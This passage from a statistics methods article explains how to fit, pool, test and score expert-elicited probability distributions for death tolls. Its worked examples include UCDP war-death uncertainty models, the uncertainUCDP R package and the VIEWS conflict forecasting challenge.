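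The coder's 1% was set with a slider, so it could easily stand for anything from a fraction of a percent to a few percent, but that imprecision is far too small to explain a gap of more than 200-fold. The model gives a probability of less than one in 10^50 that an event recorded at 13 deaths really killed 500 people. A power law through the coder's last two exceedance probabilities gives about one in 1,900. The power-law figure is only a rough guide, but the model's figure is not credible as a belief about war reporting.

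The tail is also thin for large tolls. For a recorded 100,000, the model gives a one-in-1,000 chance that the true toll exceeds about 152,000. The preprint cites estimates of deaths that range from about 25,000 to 329,000 for the Bosnian war, and from 75,000 to 2.2 million for Cambodia in the 1970s. These ranges suggest that errors in counting war deaths can be much larger than a factor of 1.5, but they are not a fair test of the model because they cover whole conflicts, including deaths that no report mentioned.

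One repair is to keep the fitted curve below the top bin and replace the rest. The analyst would average the coders' top-bin probabilities at each surveyed toll, then spread that average over a tail chosen separately, for instance from cases where investigators later established the true toll. This would not change the mean much for most small events, but it would give usable probabilities for the rare cases where the true toll is far above the reported one.

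### Adding up events

Vesco and colleagues also estimated total deaths for two countries for 2020–2022. They drew one true toll at random for each state-based event, added the draws, and repeated this 1,000 times. For Syria, the mean total was almost 60% higher than the recorded total. For Ethiopia, the mean was close to the recorded total, but the spread was much wider. There was about a 10% chance that the record was at least 10,000 deaths too low, and about the same chance that it was at least 10,000 too high.

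The difference in spread between Syria and Ethiopia comes from the sizes of their events. Syria has many small events, which get the largest relative corrections. In Ethiopia, a single entry accounts for 75,340 deaths, and the equations give that entry a mean of about 71,000. The preprint mentions event sizes but also links Syria's narrow spread to its good information. The quality of information can't be the reason, because the adopted model has no variable for it. An event recorded with 4 deaths has the same distribution in both countries.

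The simulation draws each event's toll independently, so errors in different events largely cancel when the tolls are added. For 1,000 events with 4 recorded deaths each, the model's mean total is about 6,600, and 95% of simulated totals would fall between roughly 6,350 and 6,800, even though the true toll of each event is very uncertain. In a real war, the errors probably share causes. If one monitoring group supplies most of the reports and misses the same kind of death every time, the estimates for all the events it reports will be wrong in the same direction, and the interval would need to be many times wider.

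The coders' answers support the claim that the recorded total for a country with many small events is too low, and they give a rough size for the shortfall. They do not support an interval of a few percent around the corrected total. An analyst could get a more realistic interval by drawing a coder at random for each simulated total and using that coder's fitted curves for every event. This interval would include some of the error shared across events, but not errors that all the coders make.

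### What the researchers say it leaves out

The model's largest gap is that it leaves out deaths in events nobody reported. The coders judged how many people died in events the program had recorded, so the model cannot be used to estimate how many events are missing. The preprint cites Weidmann's research on Afghanistan, where international news covered only 28.5% of deadly insurgent attacks in 2008. The researchers also did not measure how much of the difference between coders reflects experience or attitudes to risk. They warn against applying the results to other conflict databases, whose rules differ.

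The study used no true death tolls. Leaving out one coder tests whether the model predicts that coder's answers, but the coders could agree and still be wrong. All 13 learned the same rules from the same employer. *The uncounted dead* argues that the program's rules favour governments' accounts of violence, most visibly when airstrikes and shelling kill civilians. If that is right, coders trained in those rules may also underestimate those deaths, and their survey answers would carry the bias into the corrected figures.

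The model can be checked directly for a few conflicts. For Kosovo, one could compare the recorded toll of individual events with the number of victims named in the Kosovo Memory Book, which researchers regard as a nearly complete list of that war's dead. A few hundred matched events would be enough to see how often the true toll falls outside the model's 95% range, and by how much.

### Using the R package

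The package uncertainUCDP implements the equations. According to its manual, Randahl's *Parametric Mixture Models for Uncertainty Estimation of Fatalities in UCDP Conflict Data*, the user supplies a recorded toll and the type of violence, and the package returns the mean, the median, any percentile, a probability or a set of random draws. A fourth setting covers all types of violence together, which the manual calls somewhat experimental. Another function returns μ, β and w, which a user can check against a hand calculation like the one for 37.

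One of the manual's examples describes the function puncertainUCDP as giving the probability of "at least 150 fatalities", but the function returns the CDF, the probability of 150 or fewer. Under the preprint's equations, a state-based event with 100 recorded deaths has about a 26% chance of a true toll of 150 or more, so the function would return roughly 0.74, which the user has to subtract from 1.

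The random draws are useful for people who study the causes or effects of war. Instead of running a regression once on the recorded tolls, they can run it on, say, 100 datasets, each with a fresh draw for every event. The package combines the results by Rubin's rules, a standard method for analyses with missing or uncertain data. The combined coefficient is the average over the datasets, and its variance is

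W + (1 + 1/m)B,

where m is the number of datasets, W is the average squared standard error within a dataset, and B is the variance of the coefficient between datasets. If W is 0.04 and B is 0.01, 100 datasets give a variance of 0.0501, and the standard error rises from 0.20 to 0.22.

The draws have the problems described above. Their errors are independent between events, so B will be too small if the real errors share causes. Large misses almost never occur, so in a study of how wars escalate, a small recorded event would hardly ever turn out to be a massacre. For a regression on typical events, the package is still better than treating the recorded tolls as exact. For events with more than 10,000 recorded deaths, it would be sensible to rerun the analysis with the recorded tolls unchanged and compare the results.

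## Combining several experts and testing the result

The regression in the war-deaths study averaged the coders' fitted parameters, and a coder who worried about large errors had almost no effect on the result. An analyst with a panel can instead average the experts' answers, their fitted probabilities or their odds. The choice has little effect for small tolls but a large one for very large tolls.

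### Fitting before pooling, or after

Suppose a colleague of the example expert answers the same four questions with P(N≥1) = 0.50, P(N≥10) = 0.15, P(N≥100) = 0.02 and P(N≥1,000) = 0.001. The colleague thinks such accidents are a little rarer and much milder.

The analyst can fit a curve to each expert's answers and then pool the curves, or pool the answers and then fit one curve. The table compares the two methods. Every fit is the best straight line through the four normal scores plotted against the logarithms of the thresholds. This gives μ = 0.75 and σ = 3.00 for the example expert, close to the earlier values, and a μ of almost exactly 0 and σ = 2.24 for the colleague.

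| | P(N≥1) | P(N≥30) | P(N≥1,000) | P(N≥100,000) | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example expert, fitted | 0.60 | 0.19 | 0.020 | 0.00017 | 190 |
| Colleague, fitted | 0.50 | 0.06 | 0.001 | 0.0000001 | 12 |
| Average of the two fitted curves | 0.55 | 0.13 | 0.011 | 0.00008 | 101 |
| One curve fitted to the averaged answers | 0.54 | 0.13 | 0.010 | 0.00004 | 74 |
| Geometric mean of the fitted odds | 0.55 | 0.11 | 0.0045 | 0.000005 | 33 |

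The insurer's P(N≥30) is between 0.11 and 0.13 under all three pooling methods. The chance of 100,000 or more deaths varies by a factor of about 16.

Averaging the answers before fitting halves that chance because a mixture of two lognormals is not a lognormal. The averaged answers are 0.55, 0.225, 0.06 and 0.0105. Their normal scores rise by 0.88, 0.80 and 0.75 over successive factors of ten, so they no longer lie on a straight line, and the result depends on the loss function. Minimizing squared error gives a chance of about 0.000014 for 100,000 or more deaths, while a curve through the last two averaged answers gives about 0.00007.

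Fitting a distribution to each expert's answers and then combining the distributions is usually better than pooling the answers first. The analyst can check each curve against one expert's answers and show it to that expert. Fitting first also works when experts answered different questions. The 2023 AI survey used two question formats, and Adamczewski could combine the answers only by fitting a full distribution to each person's answers. Pooling first makes sense when individual experts gave too few usable answers to fit.

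To draw a random toll from the average of the fitted curves, the analyst picks one expert at random for each simulated year and draws from that expert's curve.

### Why one expert can supply the whole tail

With equal weights, the plain average of two curves is

P(N≥n) = [P₁(N≥n) + P₂(N≥n)] / 2.

At 1,000 deaths, the example expert's probability is 20 times the colleague's. At 100,000 it is more than 1,000 times as large, so the average is almost exactly half the example expert's figure. If one expert in a panel of ten has a much heavier tail than the others, then above some point the average is about a tenth of that expert's probability, and the other nine contribute almost nothing. If that expert's distribution has an infinite mean, so does the averaged distribution.

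The geometric mean of odds behaves differently. If the two experts' odds are o₁ and o₂, it gives

pooled odds = √(o₁ × o₂).

In the far tail, the geometric mean of odds is nearly the geometric mean of the two probabilities, so a very low probability lowers the result as strongly as a high one raises it. If both experts have power-law tails, the pooled tail exponent is the average of theirs. Power laws through each expert's last two answers have exponents of 0.70 for the example expert and 1.30 for the colleague. The geometric mean of odds gives 1.00, whereas a plain average of the probabilities keeps 0.70.

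The right rule depends on why the experts disagree. *Every pooling rule has its world* (Tammet, Järv and Draheim, 2026) works out the conditions under which several rules give the correct probability. Averaging is correct when the experts describe alternative cases and only one of them applies. If the example expert believes that a fire at one of these plants can spread to the next, and the colleague believes that it cannot, one of them is wrong about the mechanism, and a half-and-half mixture is a fair summary of not knowing which. The geometric mean of odds is correct, for instance, when the experts have learned from samples of the same size and the analyst wants the average of the two samples.

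If the experts hold independent pieces of evidence, neither rule is correct. The odds then multiply, and the analyst has to divide out the shared starting point, or prior π, once:

pooled odds = o₁ × o₂ × (1 − π)/π.

Suppose both experts would have given 1% to a toll of 1,000 or more before seeing their own evidence, and that their evidence is independent. Their answers of 2% and 0.1% then combine to about 0.2%, well below the plain average of about 1%. If both had said 2%, the result would be about 4%, higher than either answer, because each expert's evidence raised the probability. Few panels meet these conditions, since experts on one kind of accident have mostly read the same reports.

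*Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) argues for taking low probabilities seriously, using the example of a monster hiding under one of three beds. One expert has looked under the first bed and another under the second, and neither saw it. Someone who trusts both should be nearly sure that it is under the third, but a plain average gives that bed only 49.98%. The argument depends on the experts having looked. An expert who writes 0.1% for a catastrophe may only mean "very unlikely", but the geometric mean of odds treats that figure as if it rested on solid evidence. The plain average is therefore the safer default for rare disasters, with the geometric mean of odds reported beside it.

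### Averaging tolls, taking medians and reaching agreement

Another option is to average the tolls at each percentile instead of the probabilities at each toll. If one expert is certain of 10 deaths and another is certain of 100, averaging probabilities gives an even chance of each, while averaging percentiles gives certainty of 55, which both experts consider impossible. The two methods have the same mean. *Multi‐Model Ensembles in Infectious Disease and Public Health* gives the variance under averaged probabilities as

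Σ wᵢσᵢ² + Σ wᵢ(μᵢ − μ)²,

where each expert i has weight wᵢ, mean μᵢ and variance σᵢ², and μ is the pooled mean. The second term is the disagreement between experts. Averaging percentiles cancels that disagreement, and its variance is never larger. *Context-dependent representation of within- and between-model uncertainty* recommends averaging probabilities when the disagreement is meaningful, and averaging percentiles when it is more like sampling error.

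*Angular Combining of Forecasts of Probability Distributions* (2023) explains that averaging the probabilities of well-calibrated forecasters gives a distribution that is too wide, but that averaging percentiles may give one that is too narrow if the individual forecasts are too narrow.

Averaging percentiles does little to thin a heavy tail. For these two experts, it gives a 0.00007 chance of 100,000 or more deaths, nearly the same as averaging their probabilities, because the larger of their two tolls dominates the average. Averaging the logarithms of the tolls gives 0.00001.

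The median of the experts' exceedance probabilities is simple and resists outliers. It also gives the same curve whether the analyst takes the median probability at each value or the median value at each probability. If the experts gave probabilities for bins, the analyst should take the median exceedance probability at each threshold and then subtract adjacent medians to get the bin probabilities, because the medians of separate bins need not add up to 100%.

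In the AI survey, the median probability that machines could do every occupation was 2% within 20 years and 10% within 50, but the means were about 12% and 25% because a minority gave large probabilities. Across the milestones Adamczewski plotted, the median curve started below the mean curve and later rose above it, so it was more concentrated. The choice of pooling method changed the combined curve far more than the choice of distribution family did. Adamczewski used the median but had very low confidence that it was an improvement.

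Adamczewski also tried the geometric mean of odds after raising very low probabilities to a floor and lowering very high ones to a ceiling. With a floor of 10% and a ceiling of 90%, the result roughly matched the plain average. By that comparison, averaging amounts to ignoring the difference between 10% and 0.1%, a difference that surveys about disasters are designed to measure.

The median has the opposite fault because it can ignore a worried minority. If nine experts put the probability of 1,000 or more deaths at 0.1% and one puts it at 10%, the median is 0.1%, the geometric mean of odds is equivalent to 0.16%, and the plain average is 1.1%. Before choosing a rule, the analyst should ask the tenth expert why their estimate is so much higher. *Reference Case Methods for Expert Elicitation in Health Care Decision Making* says the equal-weight average is the most common rule in its field,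 but also asks the person running the exercise to find out why experts disagree.

Experts can also agree on a single distribution through discussion. *Pain score distribution*, a study of elbow surgery, used an online meeting to agree on one fitted curve because the individual fits differed too much to pool mathematically. A meeting can clear up a misunderstanding about the question, but it can also let the most confident person dominate, so the analyst should keep the answers people gave beforehand.

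### Withholding a threshold

How well a curve predicts the highest answer when fitted only to the others is a better test than how closely it fits all the answers.

A lognormal fitted to the example expert's first three answers predicts a probability of 0.020 at 1,000 deaths, which matches the expert's answer of 0.02. A power law through the answers at 10 and 100 predicts 0.033. For the colleague, the lognormal predicts 0.0010, which again matches the stated 0.001, while the power law predicts 0.0027.

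For the earlier expert who gave 70%, 20%, 5% and 2%, curves fitted to the first three answers underestimate the fourth. At 1,000 deaths, the lognormal predicts 0.24% and the power law 1.25%, compared with the stated 2%. The analyst should therefore ask this expert about large accidents directly instead of extending any curve fitted to the smaller ones.

Passing the test at 1,000 deaths only weakly supports a claim about 100,000. The next table extends three curves from the example expert's lower answers, without using the answer at 1,000.

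| Curve | P(N≥1,000) | P(N≥10,000) | P(N≥100,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weibull through the answers at 10 and 100 | 0.012 | 0.0002 | 0.0000001 |
| Lognormal fitted to the answers at 1, 10 and 100 | 0.020 | 0.0024 | 0.00017 |
| Power law through the answers at 10 and 100 | 0.033 | 0.011 | 0.0037 |

At 10 times the count in the last answer used, the highest and lowest predictions differ by a factor of 2.7. At 100 times that count they differ by a factor of 50, and at 1,000 times by about 37,000. Since the expert's 2% could stand for anything from 1% to 3%, the test does not exclude the Weibull and only narrowly excludes the power law, though the two curves give very different probabilities for a catastrophe. The test also checks only whether a curve agrees with the expert, so a curve can pass when both are wrong.

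Records of past events can be used for a similar test against real outcomes. *Assessing Extrapolation of Peaks Over Thresholds with Martingale Testing* (de Vilmarest and Wintenberger, 2025) describes the winning entry in a contest to estimate how often extreme rainfall occurs in 50 runs of a climate model from only four of them. Two of the three target events never occurred in those four runs. De Vilmarest and Wintenberger took the largest values in ascending order and compared each with their tail model's prediction given the smaller ones, while an imaginary gambler bet on whether the next prediction would be too high or too low. They then chose the starting point for the tail that left the gambler with the least profit.

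That is a sensible way to choose where a tail begins, but the contest only required extending four runs to 50, a factor of about 12 in frequency. The example expert's 0.02 at 1,000 deaths is about 120 times the lognormal's 0.00017 at 100,000, and there is no sequence of observed values in between to test the extrapolation on.

### Letting the experts object

The respondents to the AI survey never saw the curves that analysts later fitted to their answers. With a panel of ten, an analyst can show each expert the fit with little extra effort. *Getting Started with SHELF* demonstrates a feedback function that lists the fitted percentiles and probabilities for each distribution family, so the analyst can read them out during the interview.

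The expert should see the probabilities they did not state but the fitted curve implies. For the example expert, these include a 19% chance of 30 or more deaths, a one-in-100 chance of more than about 2,300, and a one-in-6,000 chance of 100,000 or more. It is better to ask for the expert's own figure first, because people tend to accept a precise number from a computer.

If the expert objects that 100,000 deaths is impossible because no such plant has more than 20,000 people within reach, the analyst should cap the count at 20,000 and refit. If the expert says only that one in 6,000 "feels high", the analyst can repeat the earlier conditional question about accidents that have already killed 1,000 people. The expert's agreement with one in 6,000 is weak evidence for it, since few people could tell it from one in 60,000.

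The analyst should keep the original answers alongside the revised ones. An answer that an expert changed after seeing the curve is no longer an independent check on that curve.

### Refitting and reporting the spread

The analyst should show how much the result depends on the choice made at each step. The table shows the two-expert calculation with three different tails above 1,000 deaths. The lognormal row uses the fits from the start of this section, and the other two rows use curves through each expert's last two answers.

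| P(N≥100,000) | Plain average | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|
| Weibull tails | 0.000006 | 0.00000007 |
| Lognormal tails | 0.00008 | 0.000005 |
| Power-law tails | 0.0004 | 0.00004 |

The highest figure is more than 5,000 times the lowest, although all six come from the same eight answers. The choice of tail family affects the result more than the choice of pooling rule, though the pooling rule alone changes it by a factor of 9 to 80. The report should give the range and explain which row and column are preferred and why.

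The same report can give P(N≥30) as "0.11 to 0.13" with much more confidence. Including both estimates shows the user which decisions the survey can support.

### Scoring against what happened

When the year is over, the analyst can score the forecasts against the actual toll. A good scoring rule is proper, meaning that forecasters get the best expected score by stating what they really believe. Two proper rules are common. The log score uses only the probability q that the forecaster gave to what happened:

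log score = −log₂ q.

The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) compares the whole CDF, F, with the actual toll y. For a count it is

CRPS = Σ [F(n) − 1(n ≥ y)]², summing over n = 0, 1, 2 and so on,

where 1(n ≥ y) is 1 if n is at least y and 0 otherwise. Lower is better for both. If a forecaster names a single number with certainty, the CRPS is the distance between that number and the toll.

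In a year without deaths, the log score over the survey's five bins is 1.32 for the example expert and 1.00 for the colleague, who gave that outcome 50%. In a year with 1,000 or more deaths, the scores are 5.6 and 10.0. One such year therefore outweighs the colleague's advantage in 13 quiet years. Under the CRPS, the expert's fitted curve scores about 6 in a quiet year and the colleague's about 1. In a year with exactly 1,000 deaths, they score about 900 and 980, so one such year outweighs about 16 quiet ones.

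If the example expert's 2% is right, there is an even chance of waiting 34 years or more to see a year with 1,000 or more deaths. Years with smaller tolls provide evidence sooner. If all of this expert's probabilities are right, the expert's log score will beat the colleague's by an average of 0.18 a year, and it would take about 24 years of outcomes to favour the expert over the colleague by 20 to 1. Those outcomes would provide almost no evidence about how likely a toll of 100,000 deaths is.

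*The 2023/24 VIEWS Prediction Challenge* (Hegre, Vesco and colleagues, 2024) describes a contest in which 13 teams forecast monthly deaths in armed conflicts as full distributions, each submitted as up to 1,000 random draws. The organisers expected a single year to provide little data for scoring, so they asked for forecasts for 2018 to 2023 as well as for July 2024 to June 2025. At country level, 87% of the observations were zero.

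They first scored some simple benchmarks. One forecasts no deaths anywhere, so its CRPS is the average number of deaths per country per month. Another uses each country's last 12 available monthly tolls as the forecast distribution.

| Average CRPS, country level | 2018 | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No deaths anywhere | 24 | 23 | 32 | 87 | 121 | 54 |
| Last 12 monthly tolls | 14 | 9 | 21 | 77 | 124 | 50 |

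Forecasts based on recent history were clearly better than forecasting peace everywhere in the quieter years, but slightly worse in 2022, the deadliest of the six years. Testing on 2022 alone would have led to the wrong conclusion about the two methods. *Locally tail-scale invariant scoring rules for evaluation of extreme value forecasts* (2023) explains part of the reason, which is that the CRPS gives more weight to cases with greater uncertainty. The log score does not have this property.

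To avoid infinite penalties in the log score, the organisers sorted the draws into 11 bins, from 0 to "1,001 or more", and added one draw to each bin. Every forecast therefore gives each bin a probability of at least about one in 1,000. This version of the score cannot distinguish between forecasts that differ only above 1,000, and neither can a tournament that scores only whether tolls pass 1,000.

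Good models often differ very little in score. In *Forests of Uncertaint(r)ees*, Mittermaier, Bohne and colleagues (2026) submitted forecasts for small grid cells in Africa and the Middle East, where fewer than 0.4% of monthly observations in the training data were above zero. Their model's yearly CRPS correlated at 0.99998 with total deaths, so the score mostly reflected how violent the year was. On average, their best models beat the best benchmark by 0.007 in CRPS.

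To check whether the 0.007 improvement in CRPS was meaningful, they simulated forecasts of known quality. Replacing 10% of the correct non-zero forecasts with zeros raised the CRPS by 0.018 to 0.027, and they concluded that their improvement was real. On that scale, 0.007 corresponds to about three or four percentage points of accuracy. But the simulated tolls were all based on observations below 1,000 deaths, and the real scores for 2021 and 2022 fell outside the simulated range because of a few very large events. The simulation therefore supports the model for ordinary levels of violence but does not test how well it forecasts very large events.

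Rankings also change as outcomes come in. In February 2025, PRIO, the Oslo peace research institute that launched the contest, reported that the history-based benchmark was leading at both country and grid level. Mittermaier and colleagues later reported that their models ranked first among the contestants' entries at grid level.

More data would not fully solve the problem for tails. *Why scoring functions cannot assess tail properties* (2019) proves that no proper scoring rule can reliably separate a distribution with the right tail from one with the wrong tail. For example, an analyst could replace the lognormal above 10 million deaths with a power law heavy enough to make the mean infinite. The expected score would barely change because such outcomes are so improbable, and starting the power law at a higher point makes the difference arbitrarily small. The CRPS is also guaranteed to be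 proper only for distributions with finite means, so an analyst should cap a power law this heavy before scoring it.

Allen, Koh and colleagues (2024), in *Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts*, propose two checks on forecasts above a high threshold. The first compares how often outcomes exceeded the threshold with how often the forecasts implied they would. The second compares the sizes of the outcomes that exceeded it with the forecast tails. Both are necessary because a forecaster can be right about how often outcomes exceed the threshold and wrong about their size, or the reverse.

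An analyst can apply the first check to a panel that covers many hazards. Forecasting 40 kinds of accident for each of five years produces 200 forecasts. If the average forecast probability of 1,000 or more deaths is 2%, about four of the 200 outcomes should reach that toll. Any count from one to eight would be consistent with the forecasts, even if the accidents are independent, so the check would catch a panel that was wrong by a factor of ten but probably not by a factor of two. Four events are far too few for the second check.

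### What to publish

A reader should be able to redo the fit with different choices. *The use of expert elicitation in environmental health impact assessment* describes a study of genetically modified crops whose researchers published disaggregated results because they considered the disagreement among experts one of their most important findings. Names can stay private, since experts may answer more freely anonymously. *Structured expert elicitation for long-term survival outcomes in health technology assessment* lists details about the panel that reports should include, such as how the researchers found the experts, and the experts' conflicts of interest, their training and the evidence they received.

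For a fitted count distribution, the report should also include:

- **Raw answers:** each expert's probabilities as given, the exact wording of the questions, and every later repair or revision.
- **Family:** the distribution or interpolation method, the rule for producing whole numbers, and each expert's fitted parameters.
- **Loss:** the measure of misfit, any weights, and a table of stated against fitted probabilities.
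- **Pooling:** the rule, the weights, and whether pooling came before or after fitting.
- **Tail rule:** where the tail starts, its exponent or formula, and whether that came from the experts, from records or from the family.
- **Cap:** the largest possible count, the reason for it, and what happens to the probability above it.
- **Spread:** the results under at least two tails and two pooling rules, and the outcome of the withheld-threshold test.
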